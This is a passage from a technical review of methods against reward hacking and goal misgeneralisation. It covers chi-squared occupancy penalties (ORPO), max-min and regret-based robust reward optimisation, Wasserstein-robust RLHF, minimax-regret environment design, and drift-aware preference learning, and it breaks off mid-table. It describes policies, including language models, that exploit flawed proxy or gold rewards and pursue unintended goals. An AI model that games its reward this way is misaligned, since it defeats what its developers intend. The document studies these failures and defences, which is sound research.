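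G − rD = Σ (μ − μ₀)(P − rT) ≤ √(E₀[(P − rT)²] · χ²), with χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀.

E₀ is the average over the base policy's visits, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have moved. The average works out as 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r², so

D ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the bound is about +0.19 standard deviations at χ² = 2 and −0.25 at χ² = 4. The same proxy gain therefore guarantees an improvement in the true reward when the policy moved less to get it, but not when it moved further. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the highest value the bound can reach at a given χ² falls as r falls, so dividing by r does not favour a poor proxy.

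The bound is positive only if G/√χ² is above √(1 − r²), which is hard to satisfy. For best-of-n sampling with bell-shaped proxy scores, the proxy and the true reward must have the following correlations among responses to the same prompt. The last column shows the share of response pairs that the proxy would rank correctly at each correlation if the true rewards were bell-shaped too.

| n | Proxy gain | χ² | Correlation needed | Pairs ranked correctly |
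|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.76 | 77% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | 0.91 | 86% |

Reward models as accurate as Eisenstein and colleagues' largest (about 71% on Reddit summaries, measured against noisy human choices) might be accurate enough for a guarantee with best-of-4, but probably not with best-of-64. Best-of-64 can still work well without the guarantee. The bound is low because it allows for true rewards that disagree with the proxy on exactly the responses that the new policy makes more likely.

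The bound can also miss a real improvement. In one of the paper's counterexamples, with r set to 0.5, three situations are equally common under the base policy. Their true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The agent can replace the second situation with the first, but it can't influence the third. Doing so raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, yet the bound is −0.60, and it is not above zero for any other policy. The proxy gain is small for the distance the policy moves because much of the proxy's variation is outside the agent's control.

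### Why visits matter more than actions

The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. In a long task, a small change in those probabilities can lead the agent to very different states. Suppose a driving agent leaves the road permanently with probability 0.1% per step under the base policy and 1% under the new one. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.014 nats, but over 100 steps the chance of ending up off the road rises from 10% to 63%. Similarly, in a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that stayed close to the base policy's actions but gave slightly less insulin sent the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

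Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a very general class of penalties on action probabilities cannot rule this out. No matter how a designer scales the penalty, there is some environment with an r-correlated proxy in which a policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the response doesn't affect any later state. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

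Using χ² rather than KL also matters, because χ² puts a much larger penalty on behaviour that the base policy hardly ever shows. If training makes a behaviour a hundred times as common, that behaviour counts as 99 in the average that defines χ² but only 4.6 in the one that defines the KL divergence.

The paper's algorithm, ORPO, maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ². The theoretical value of λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Calculating the visits exactly is infeasible in a large environment, so ORPO trains a discriminator network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates log(μ/μ₀), and ORPO uses this estimate to calculate the penalty.

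### Results in five environments

Besides traffic, the researchers used a pandemic simulator, whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the diabetes simulator, whose proxy prioritizes the price of insulin. The fourth test was a small gridworld where a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there. The fifth was RLHF with a gold reward model. The table shows true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

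| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, and the penalty on visits prevented this. With the penalty, training achieved about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and glucose but only 11% in the pandemic simulator, where the best policy presumably behaves very differently from the base policy. In RLHF, penalizing visits is equivalent to penalizing actions, so the only difference is whether the penalty uses χ² or KL, and this had a small effect. The researchers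 didn't train a language model on the gold model because they found that a policy could hack it too.

These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Finding that strength required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

### Solving for the adversary

ORPO maximises a lower bound, which may be below the actual worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) works out the worst case itself, over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy on the visits of a reference policy (its name for the base policy). It also fixes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the policies' scores but not their order.

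The paper uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter route gives the same answer. On the rescaled measure, any reward in the set has the form

T = rP + √(1 − r²) U,

where U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The relative change in visits, μ/μ₀ − 1, splits in the same way into GP + W, where W is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance χ² − G². The true gain is then

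D = rG + √(1 − r²) E₀[UW] ≥ rG − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G²)).

The worst case is U = −W/√(χ² − G²). The adversary keeps only as much of the proxy as the correlation requires and uses the rest of the reward to penalise changes in behaviour that the proxy doesn't explain.

In the example with r = 0.8 and G = 1, the exact worst case is +0.20 at χ² = 2 and −0.24 at χ² = 4, close to ORPO's bound. Both formulas are zero when G = √((1 − r²)χ²), so they certify the same policies as no worse than the base policy. Maximizing them can still select different policies because their penalties differ. Relative to the proxy gain, ORPO's penalty has weight √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 at r = 0.3. The max-min penalty has weight √(1 − r²)/r, which is 3.2 at the same r, but it applies only to the unexplained part of the change.

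Because a formula gives the adversary's worst-case reward, training doesn't need a second agent to play the adversary. The algorithm first measures the proxy's mean and spread under the reference policy. It then repeatedly collects trajectories from the current policy, updates the discriminator, estimates G and χ², and improves the policy with PPO. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO updated its discriminator too few times per round, so the policy could avoid part of the penalty for entering states the reference policy never visits. They train their discriminator for longer and also test a version of ORPO with the same change.

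A set this broad includes some absurd rewards. A linear variant narrows it by requiring the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, so the adversary can only choose the weights. A designer can read those weights to see which part of the reward the policy is most exposed to. Like inverse reward design, the variant depends on having the right features. When the researchers evaluated it with features it hadn't trained on, its advantage shrank, while the general method lost little.

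### Worst-case reward and ordinary reward

On ordinary true reward, the new methods did about as well as ORPO.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
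| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

In the RLHF test, an ensemble of reward models reached the highest proxy score but only 16.12 on the gold model.

The gap in worst-case reward is very large. The next table shows it on a scale where the reference policy scores zero, with ORPO's penalty set to match the same r.

| Environment | r | ORPO | Max-min |
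|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −51,300 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −292,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −255 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −9.2 | −1.4 |

All of these scores are negative. The reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set, so a developer who cared only about the worst case would have done better to keep it. A policy that solved the max-min problem couldn't score below zero, which means training stopped well short of the solution. The scores also leave out states that the reference policy never visited, where the adversary could make the reward arbitrarily low.

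ORPO fell short of its theory in a similar way. In the tomato world, its true reward was below 1 at every penalty strength matched to an r between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas the reference policy earned about 6 and ORPO with a tuned strength earned 9.1. The theorem rules this out for a policy that really maximises the penalised score, provided that r is no higher than the actual correlation. The most likely cause is the estimate of the visits. The guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to the trained policy.

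Because the worst reward may be unrealistic, Liu and colleagues also tested the trained traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. These results are better evidence of practical robustness than the worst-case scores.

### Regret instead of worst-case value

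Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the learned reward and allow limited changes to it. They limit the changes using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. Since only the average reward matters to a policy that can't learn more about the reward, this limit simplifies to letting an adversary change the scores of each prompt's responses by at most δ in total.

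The obvious next step would be to maximise the worst-case score. If π gives the policy's probability for each response and s its learned score, the worst-case score is Σ πᵢsᵢ − δ max πᵢ, because the adversary spends its whole budget on lowering the likeliest response. The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is and ignores which response it concentrates on. Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead, which is

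max over i of { sᵢ − Σ πⱼsⱼ + δ(1 − πᵢ) }.

The adversary now spends its budget on raising a single response that has a high score and too little probability.

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case score | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best worst-case score | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| Least worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | **0.75** |

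Maximising the worst-case score splits the probability evenly between the first two responses, despite the one-point difference between them. The paper objects to this as too cautious. If the first response really is better, the even split loses a lot of reward, and the worst-case score doesn't include that loss. Minimising regret takes it into account, so the policy hedges but still favours the response with the higher score.

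In training, the method gives a bonus to the response that the adversary would raise. The algorithm adds this bonus to GRPO, a common training method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It uses no KL penalty, and it estimates the maximum from sampled responses because there are too many possible responses to list. On a benchmark with a gold reward model, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Maximising the worst-case score reached only 0.79, which is worse than training without any robust method. These scores are the peaks of each run, and finding them requires the gold model.

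The bonus works against some of the safeguards in earlier sections. A response with a high score and a low probability may be an overlooked good answer or a hack that the policy has just begun to learn. When two responses' scores differ by g, the regret rule gives the higher-scoring one a probability of (1 + g/δ)/2 if g is less than δ, and a probability of 1 otherwise, so it never prefers the lower-scoring one. If gibberish scores 5, an honest answer scores 2 and δ is 2, the policy always produces gibberish. The rule limits how strongly a policy responds to small differences in score, but it can't detect a large error in the reward model.

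### Whether anyone can know the size of the set

The shape of the set determines which reward errors a policy is protected against. A correlation set allows huge errors on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, while the Wasserstein set limits the error on every response to at most δ. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) instead builds Wasserstein, KL and χ² sets around the preference data, to prepare for users whose tastes differ from the raters'. The KL and χ² sets can only reweight preferences that already occur in the data, so if every rater preferred long answers, they would contain no population that prefers short ones. None of these three sets is designed for a reward model that is wrong about the raters' own preferences.

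Every method also needs a number for the size of the set, and the results depend heavily on it. In traffic, the max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy at only two of the nine values of r tried, 0.3 and 0.4. In the pandemic and glucose simulators it needed r between 0.7 and 0.9, and in the tomato world between 0.2 and 0.6. At r = 0.1 the trained policy was worse than the reference in all four environments, even though a smaller r enlarges the set and should keep the policy near the reference. The heavy penalty at this value may magnify errors in the estimated visits.

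Liu and colleagues chose the r that gave the best worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and the values they chose worked in these environments. But when a policy has a positive proxy gain, assuming a higher r automatically improves its worst-case score, so this method favors trusting the proxy. For developers who know nothing about r, they suggest a moderate value, and found 0.3 to 0.4 the most robust in the traffic and tomato tests. But at r = 0.4, the pandemic and glucose policies did worse than the reference.

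People could instead measure r by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour. This is attractive because they would judge only once, before training. Developers could then measure G and χ² throughout training without the true reward, and stop when the bound drops below zero. If 100 independent judgements gave a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the bound for G = 1 and χ² = 2 shrinks from 0.19 to about 0.02. A few hundred more judgements would recover much of that loss.

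Rare errors are harder to deal with. Suppose again that one response in a thousand contains a phrase that earns an undeserved 10 points, and the proxy is right about everything else. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the actual correlation is about 0.95. But a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of not including the phrase, in which case the measured correlation is 1. At r = 1 the penalty vanishes, so the policy can use the phrase in every response.

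The Wasserstein budget is even harder to measure, because it limits the total error over all possible responses to a prompt. If a reward model misjudged a million responses by only 0.1 points each, the total would be 100,000, and a δ of that size would make the policy choose almost at random. Any δ small enough to be useful therefore almost certainly excludes the true reward. Wang and colleagues adjust δ during training according to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. That may be a sensible way to set the strength of the hedge, but it doesn't estimate how wrong the reward model is.

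## Minimising regret when training cannot tell two goals apart

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese, and in nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and it would earn almost the same reward either way. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will run there efficiently and ignore the cheese. This failure, in which an agent is still competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

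Penalties on uncertain scores don't help here, because every score is correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) instead train the agent in the mazes where it has the most regret. The adversary now chooses the environment rather than the reward. They call reaching the corner a "proxy goal", but nobody trains the agent on it, so it is not a proxy reward in the sense used so far.

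### Why average reward can hide the wrong goal

Each maze layout is a level, θ. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ, between 0 and 1, and let G(π; θ) be its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in that level. A level separates the two goals if some policy that is optimal for reaching the corner falls short of the best cheese return by more than a constant C. In the other levels, every policy that is optimal for the corner is also optimal for the cheese. Separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

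Ordinary training maximises the average return, but in practice it may fall short of the maximum by a small amount, up to ε. A policy that pursues the corner loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in the separating ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce this policy. In deployment, the policy can lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, its average loss is at most 0.001 in training but can exceed 0.45 in deployment.

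The share α doesn't matter if training minimises the largest regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every level, and the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

max G(π; θ) ≤ ε,

with the maximum over all levels. Its average regret can't exceed its largest regret, so it loses at most ε in deployment, however common separating levels are there. The converse also holds: a policy that stays within ε of the best return for every possible mix of levels must pass this test. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the largest, the bound rises to ε + η.

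Maximising the lowest return would not give the same protection. When walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero, so an adversary that looks for low returns can keep choosing impossible mazes. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of the mazes such adversaries stored under most training mixes were impossible, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Regret is zero in an impossible maze because no policy could have done better.

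### How an adversary finds high-regret levels

Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret with the help of a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains the agent the developers want, called the protagonist, alongside an antagonist and a generator that builds environments. The protagonist and antagonist each make several attempts at every environment, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist get more reward when this difference is large, and the protagonist gets more when it is small. The generator gets no reward for an impossible environment, since both agents fail. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility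 using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist may also fail at first in an environment that is hard but possible, which makes the estimated regret zero there too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that keep a store of levels instead of training a generator. PLR⊥ draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. It trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and stores the copies with high regret, so it can turn one separating level into many.

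The researchers paired each method with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return there. The oracle estimate replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculates from the maze. If the shortest route to the cheese takes 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.999, the maximum return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. If the mouse always goes to the corner instead, the oracle estimate is 0.98. The practical estimate is similar if the mouse once reached the cheese quickly by accident, but zero if it has never reached the cheese.

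### The gridworld experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three environments, each a 13-by-13 grid. The training reward was correct in every level of all three.

| Environment | Rewarded | Ordinary levels | Separating levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed independently |
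| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, the unintended goal is to collect keys for their own sake. This works well when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

The share of separating levels in the training mix ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with other runs at zero and 100%. The comparison method was domain randomisation, which trains on levels drawn at random from the mix. At the lowest positive share, a run of 200 million steps would include about 16 separating mazes out of roughly 1.6 million. After training, the researchers tested each agent on 256 levels from the separating generator.

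Domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation until separating levels made up about 10% of the total in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents did well in ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish in separating ones, so they hadn't simply failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were separating, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested.

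Longer training with domain randomisation was not an adequate substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run in the two cheese environments, because they also tried out levels they didn't train on.

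Without the oracle, the results were less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. High returns are hard to achieve by chance when there are only three chests, so the agent's best recorded return can be far below the true maximum. The regret estimates for separating levels were then too low, and the adversary chose those levels too rarely. Even in Cheese in the Corner, some agents performed badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

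Every method also became less robust as separating levels became rarer. PLR⊥ can only store levels it has drawn, and the version of ACCEL in the main experiments could copy separating levels but could not turn an ordinary level into one. When ACCEL could move the cheese anywhere, it prevented goal misgeneralisation even with no separating levels in the training mix.

### Estimating regret without an oracle

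Later work on estimating regret has mostly aimed to make agents more capable, not to correct their goals. One alternative is to choose levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This measure is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it because common estimates of regret correlate poorly with it. If the mouse always goes to the corner and misses the cheese, p and the measure are both zero, although the regret is high.

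Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, use the agent's own predictions. Let V(s) be the return the current policy can expect from state s onwards. In an environment without randomness, some policy can reach any state that the agent has reached and continue from there, so

regret ≥ max over t of { discounted rewards before t + γᵗ V(sₜ) } − V(s₀).

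Suppose a mouse has an expected return of 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.9 after picking up a key. Ignoring the discount, its regret is at least 0.4, even if it then makes a mistake and earns nothing on that attempt. The full method averages these estimates along the trajectory. It can estimate regret without a successful attempt, provided its predictions of return are accurate.

Mead and colleagues also train a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. The generator can then receive reward for individual parts of the maze, and does not have to build parts the agent never sees. The new estimate outperformed earlier ones, and combining it with this generator gave the largest advantage in big environments.

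Overestimated values can give an impossible maze a high score, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. They did not test goal misgeneralisation, where this rule could be harmful. If a mouse mistakenly predicts a reward in an empty corner, the new estimate might well give the maze a high score, but the rule would set that score to zero if the mouse had never reached the cheese in that maze.

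### When regret cannot be reduced

Even exact regret can lead the adversary to the wrong levels if the agent can't see all the information it needs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1, and training can't remove it.

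Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes, in which the agent scores 0.9 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it fails. An agent that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 in each, which is less than its regret in the T-mazes. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and never solves an ordinary maze therefore still minimises the largest regret. The adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, and learning stagnates.

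Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee weakens for the same reason. When the agent can't see the whole level, their bound on the loss in deployment becomes ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. If deployment consists entirely of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, g is 1 − 0 = 1. An agent could lose at most 0.9 there, so the bound guarantees nothing.

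Beukman and colleagues address this problem by minimising regret in stages. The first stage finds a policy that minimises the largest regret, then holds its behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. The second stage removes those levels and minimises the largest regret in the rest, changing the policy only in situations where its behaviour is not yet fixed. Further stages repeat this until no levels are left. The original guarantee still holds, and each stage either reduces the largest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

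The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this in a few stages. In one test, an agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed the answer, while others hid it and multiplied the reward by ten. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, and failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi matched PLR⊥ when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible. In a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, ReMiDi averaged 257 points and PLR⊥ averaged −50.

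The researchers built these tests around irreducible regret and gave the methods exact regret values. They say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imprecise regret estimates keep the adversary from concentrating on the same levels. ReMiDi also has to determine which situations could have arisen in earlier levels, which may be impractical in a larger environment.

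### Which goal the agent learns

The argument about average reward shows that an agent may learn the wrong goal, but not which goal it will learn. That depends partly on the agent's input. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented the dish six times in the agent's observations and the cheese only once. When they represented the dish only once, all the methods were somewhat robust even with few separating levels. The extra copies of the dish made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

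Earlier training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to find a second object. They tested 108 agents in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did.

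The agent kept its preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. This suggests that developers should introduce environments that separate the two goals early, before the agent learns an unintended goal. But the second stage never made the agent choose between the old goal and the new one, so the experiment doesn't show how well forcing that choice would remove an old preference.

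### The reward must be right where the goals separate

Minimising regret over environments addresses ambiguity about what the agent has learned, not errors in the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the two goals. If a faulty sensor also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, a mouse that went there could have no measured regret, and the adversary would have no reason to choose that maze.

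The adversary could even make a faulty reward more harmful. Suppose a bug in a few rare mazes pays 10 points the first time the mouse touches a certain wall. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese has a measured regret of about 10 in those mazes, so the adversary would keep choosing them until the mouse learned to exploit the bug. Under domain randomisation, the mouse might rarely encounter the bug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal in them as uncertain.

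People may also be unable to supply the correct reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that should label code accurately, including adversarial code whose faults are too subtle for a human evaluator to detect. A different goal, such as giving the label the evaluator would give, could produce the same labels on simple code. The two goals lead to different labels only on the difficult code, where the evaluator can't tell which label to reward. Generating more of that code would not help without a better way to check it.

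The environment generator must also be able to produce levels that separate the two goals, because the guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose. With no such levels in the training mix, ACCEL succeeded only because its edits could move the cheese. Developers don't have to know the unintended goal in advance or find the separating levels themselves, but they do have to decide what can vary. If they never think of putting the cheese outside the corner, the adversary can't test whether the mouse would follow it.

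## Rewards that drift and reward models that are retrained

The methods so far assume that the true reward stays the same while the agent learns. But the training target can move even if the agent does nothing to change what people want. People's preferences may drift, so that old feedback no longer describes them and becomes misleading. Or preferences may stay the same while developers retrain the reward model, usually because the policy has started to produce responses that the old one misjudges. Old feedback remains valid in that case.

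### Regret against a moving target

Researchers often study drift in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent picks one of K options, or arms, in each of T rounds and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let each arm's average reward change from round to round. If μ*ₜ is the highest average reward available in round t, and μₜ is the average reward of the agent's choice, the dynamic regret is the expected value of

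Σ (μ*ₜ − μₜ).

A weaker standard compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.8 in the first half of the rounds and 0.2 in the second, while arm B does the reverse. Each arm averages 0.5 overall, so an agent that always picks A has no regret by this standard, but its dynamic regret is 0.3 per round. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) connects the two standards by comparing the agent with a policy that may switch arms a limited number of times.

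No agent can do well if rewards change arbitrarily in every round, so Besbes and colleagues limit the total change. Their variation budget V is an upper limit on

Σ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)|,

which adds up the largest change in any arm's average from each round to the next. The swap between A and B uses 0.6 of this budget whether it happens overnight or over a thousand rounds.

Besbes and colleagues prove that in the worst case every agent has a dynamic regret of at least order (KV)^⅓ T^⅔, and that a suitable algorithm comes close to this bound. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains the bound with a hard case that divides time into epochs of about K^⅓(T/V)^⅔ rounds. In each epoch one arm is slightly better than the rest, and a different arm may be best in the next. With K = 2 arms, T = 10,000 rounds and a budget of V = 2, an epoch lasts about 370 rounds and the best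 arm's mean reward is only 0.07 higher, so an agent needs most of the epoch to gather enough evidence to identify that arm.

If V stays fixed as T grows, average regret per round still falls towards zero, though more slowly than with constant rewards. If V grows in proportion to T, as it would if tastes kept drifting at the same speed, the average does not fall to zero. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a similar lower bound for rewards that are weighted sums of d features, with d^⅔ in place of K^⅓.

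*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) points out that even with less noisy feedback, an agent must keep checking arms that may have improved since it last tried them. A chatbot that stopped giving short answers because users disliked them would get no feedback on them if users later came to prefer them. Developers also rarely know the budget V in advance. The paper shows that even with noiseless rewards, a single policy for every budget can incur a penalty that grows at least as fast as (T/K)^¼, compared with policies designed for the right budget.

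### Three ways to forget

An agent can respond to drift by gradually reducing the weight of old data, using only a recent window of data, or discarding all its data and starting again. It may restart on a fixed schedule or when a statistical test detects a change. Each method has to balance noise against lag, because old data help average out random errors but are out of date.

For example, a developer might collect one rating a day of a style of answer. Each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the true average opinion rises by 0.01 a day. The average of the last w ratings then has a random error with a standard deviation of 1/√w. It lags behind current opinion by 0.01(w − 1)/2, because its ratings are (w − 1)/2 days old on average.

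| Window (days) | Noise | Lag | Total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.19 | 0.13 | **0.23** |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The best window is 27 days. If opinion moved ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 126 days. In general, the best length grows as the ratio of noise to drift raised to the power ⅔, the same power as in the epoch length above.

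A discounted average forgets gradually, giving a k-day-old rating a weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.93, its noise, lag and total error are almost the same as those of the 27-day window. The two differ more after a sudden change. If opinion jumps by one point overnight, the window is still off by 0.63 points after ten new ratings, and the discounted average by 0.48.

An agent that restarted on the day of the jump would have no lag by then, only noise of 0.32. But it first has to detect the jump, and it may need about ten ratings to distinguish the change clearly from noise. A false alarm would also make it discard good data. Steady drift is harder for this method because there is no particular day to detect.

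### Discounting old preferences

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies gradual forgetting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy π's implicit reward for response y, where π₀ is the base policy and τ corresponds to the strength of the KL penalty. Training adjusts π so that differences in this implicit reward predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula.

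For comparison i, made at time tᵢ, let hᵢ be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) minimises

Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log(1 + exp(−hᵢ)),

where T is the present and γ now discounts the past instead of the future. At γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95 a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

If preferences change after step 80 of 100, only 20% of the data reflect the new ones, and ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting older data with γ = 0.95 gives the new data about 65% of the weight. It also adds noise, since the 100 weighted steps are equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones, and it magnifies recent errors. If careless raters labeled the last five steps, their labels would carry 23% of the weight instead of 5%.

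The paper's guarantee covers policies whose preferences between responses depend on a weighted sum of d features. It assumes that the base policy's responses vary enough to cover all the features, that every time step has some data, and that the weights of the best policy move by no more than a known total B. With n comparisons and γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the policy's shortfall in present reward is at most of order

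d B^½ n^−¼,

ignoring logarithms. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for typical methods that assume constant preferences. In this setting more data also means a longer period of collection. If preferences keep drifting at a steady speed, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound becomes larger. It shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n.

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with eight features and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting the final preferences. A sliding window eventually matched NS-DPO, but it needed more training steps. This was true even for the best window, which covered 33 time steps and contained only the new preferences. The total movement B was about 3.1, so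 the recommended γ in theory was about 0.94, but any value from 0.5 to 0.9 led to about the same final accuracy.

The researchers then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets in which they simulated the drift.

| Dataset | Old preferences | New preferences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
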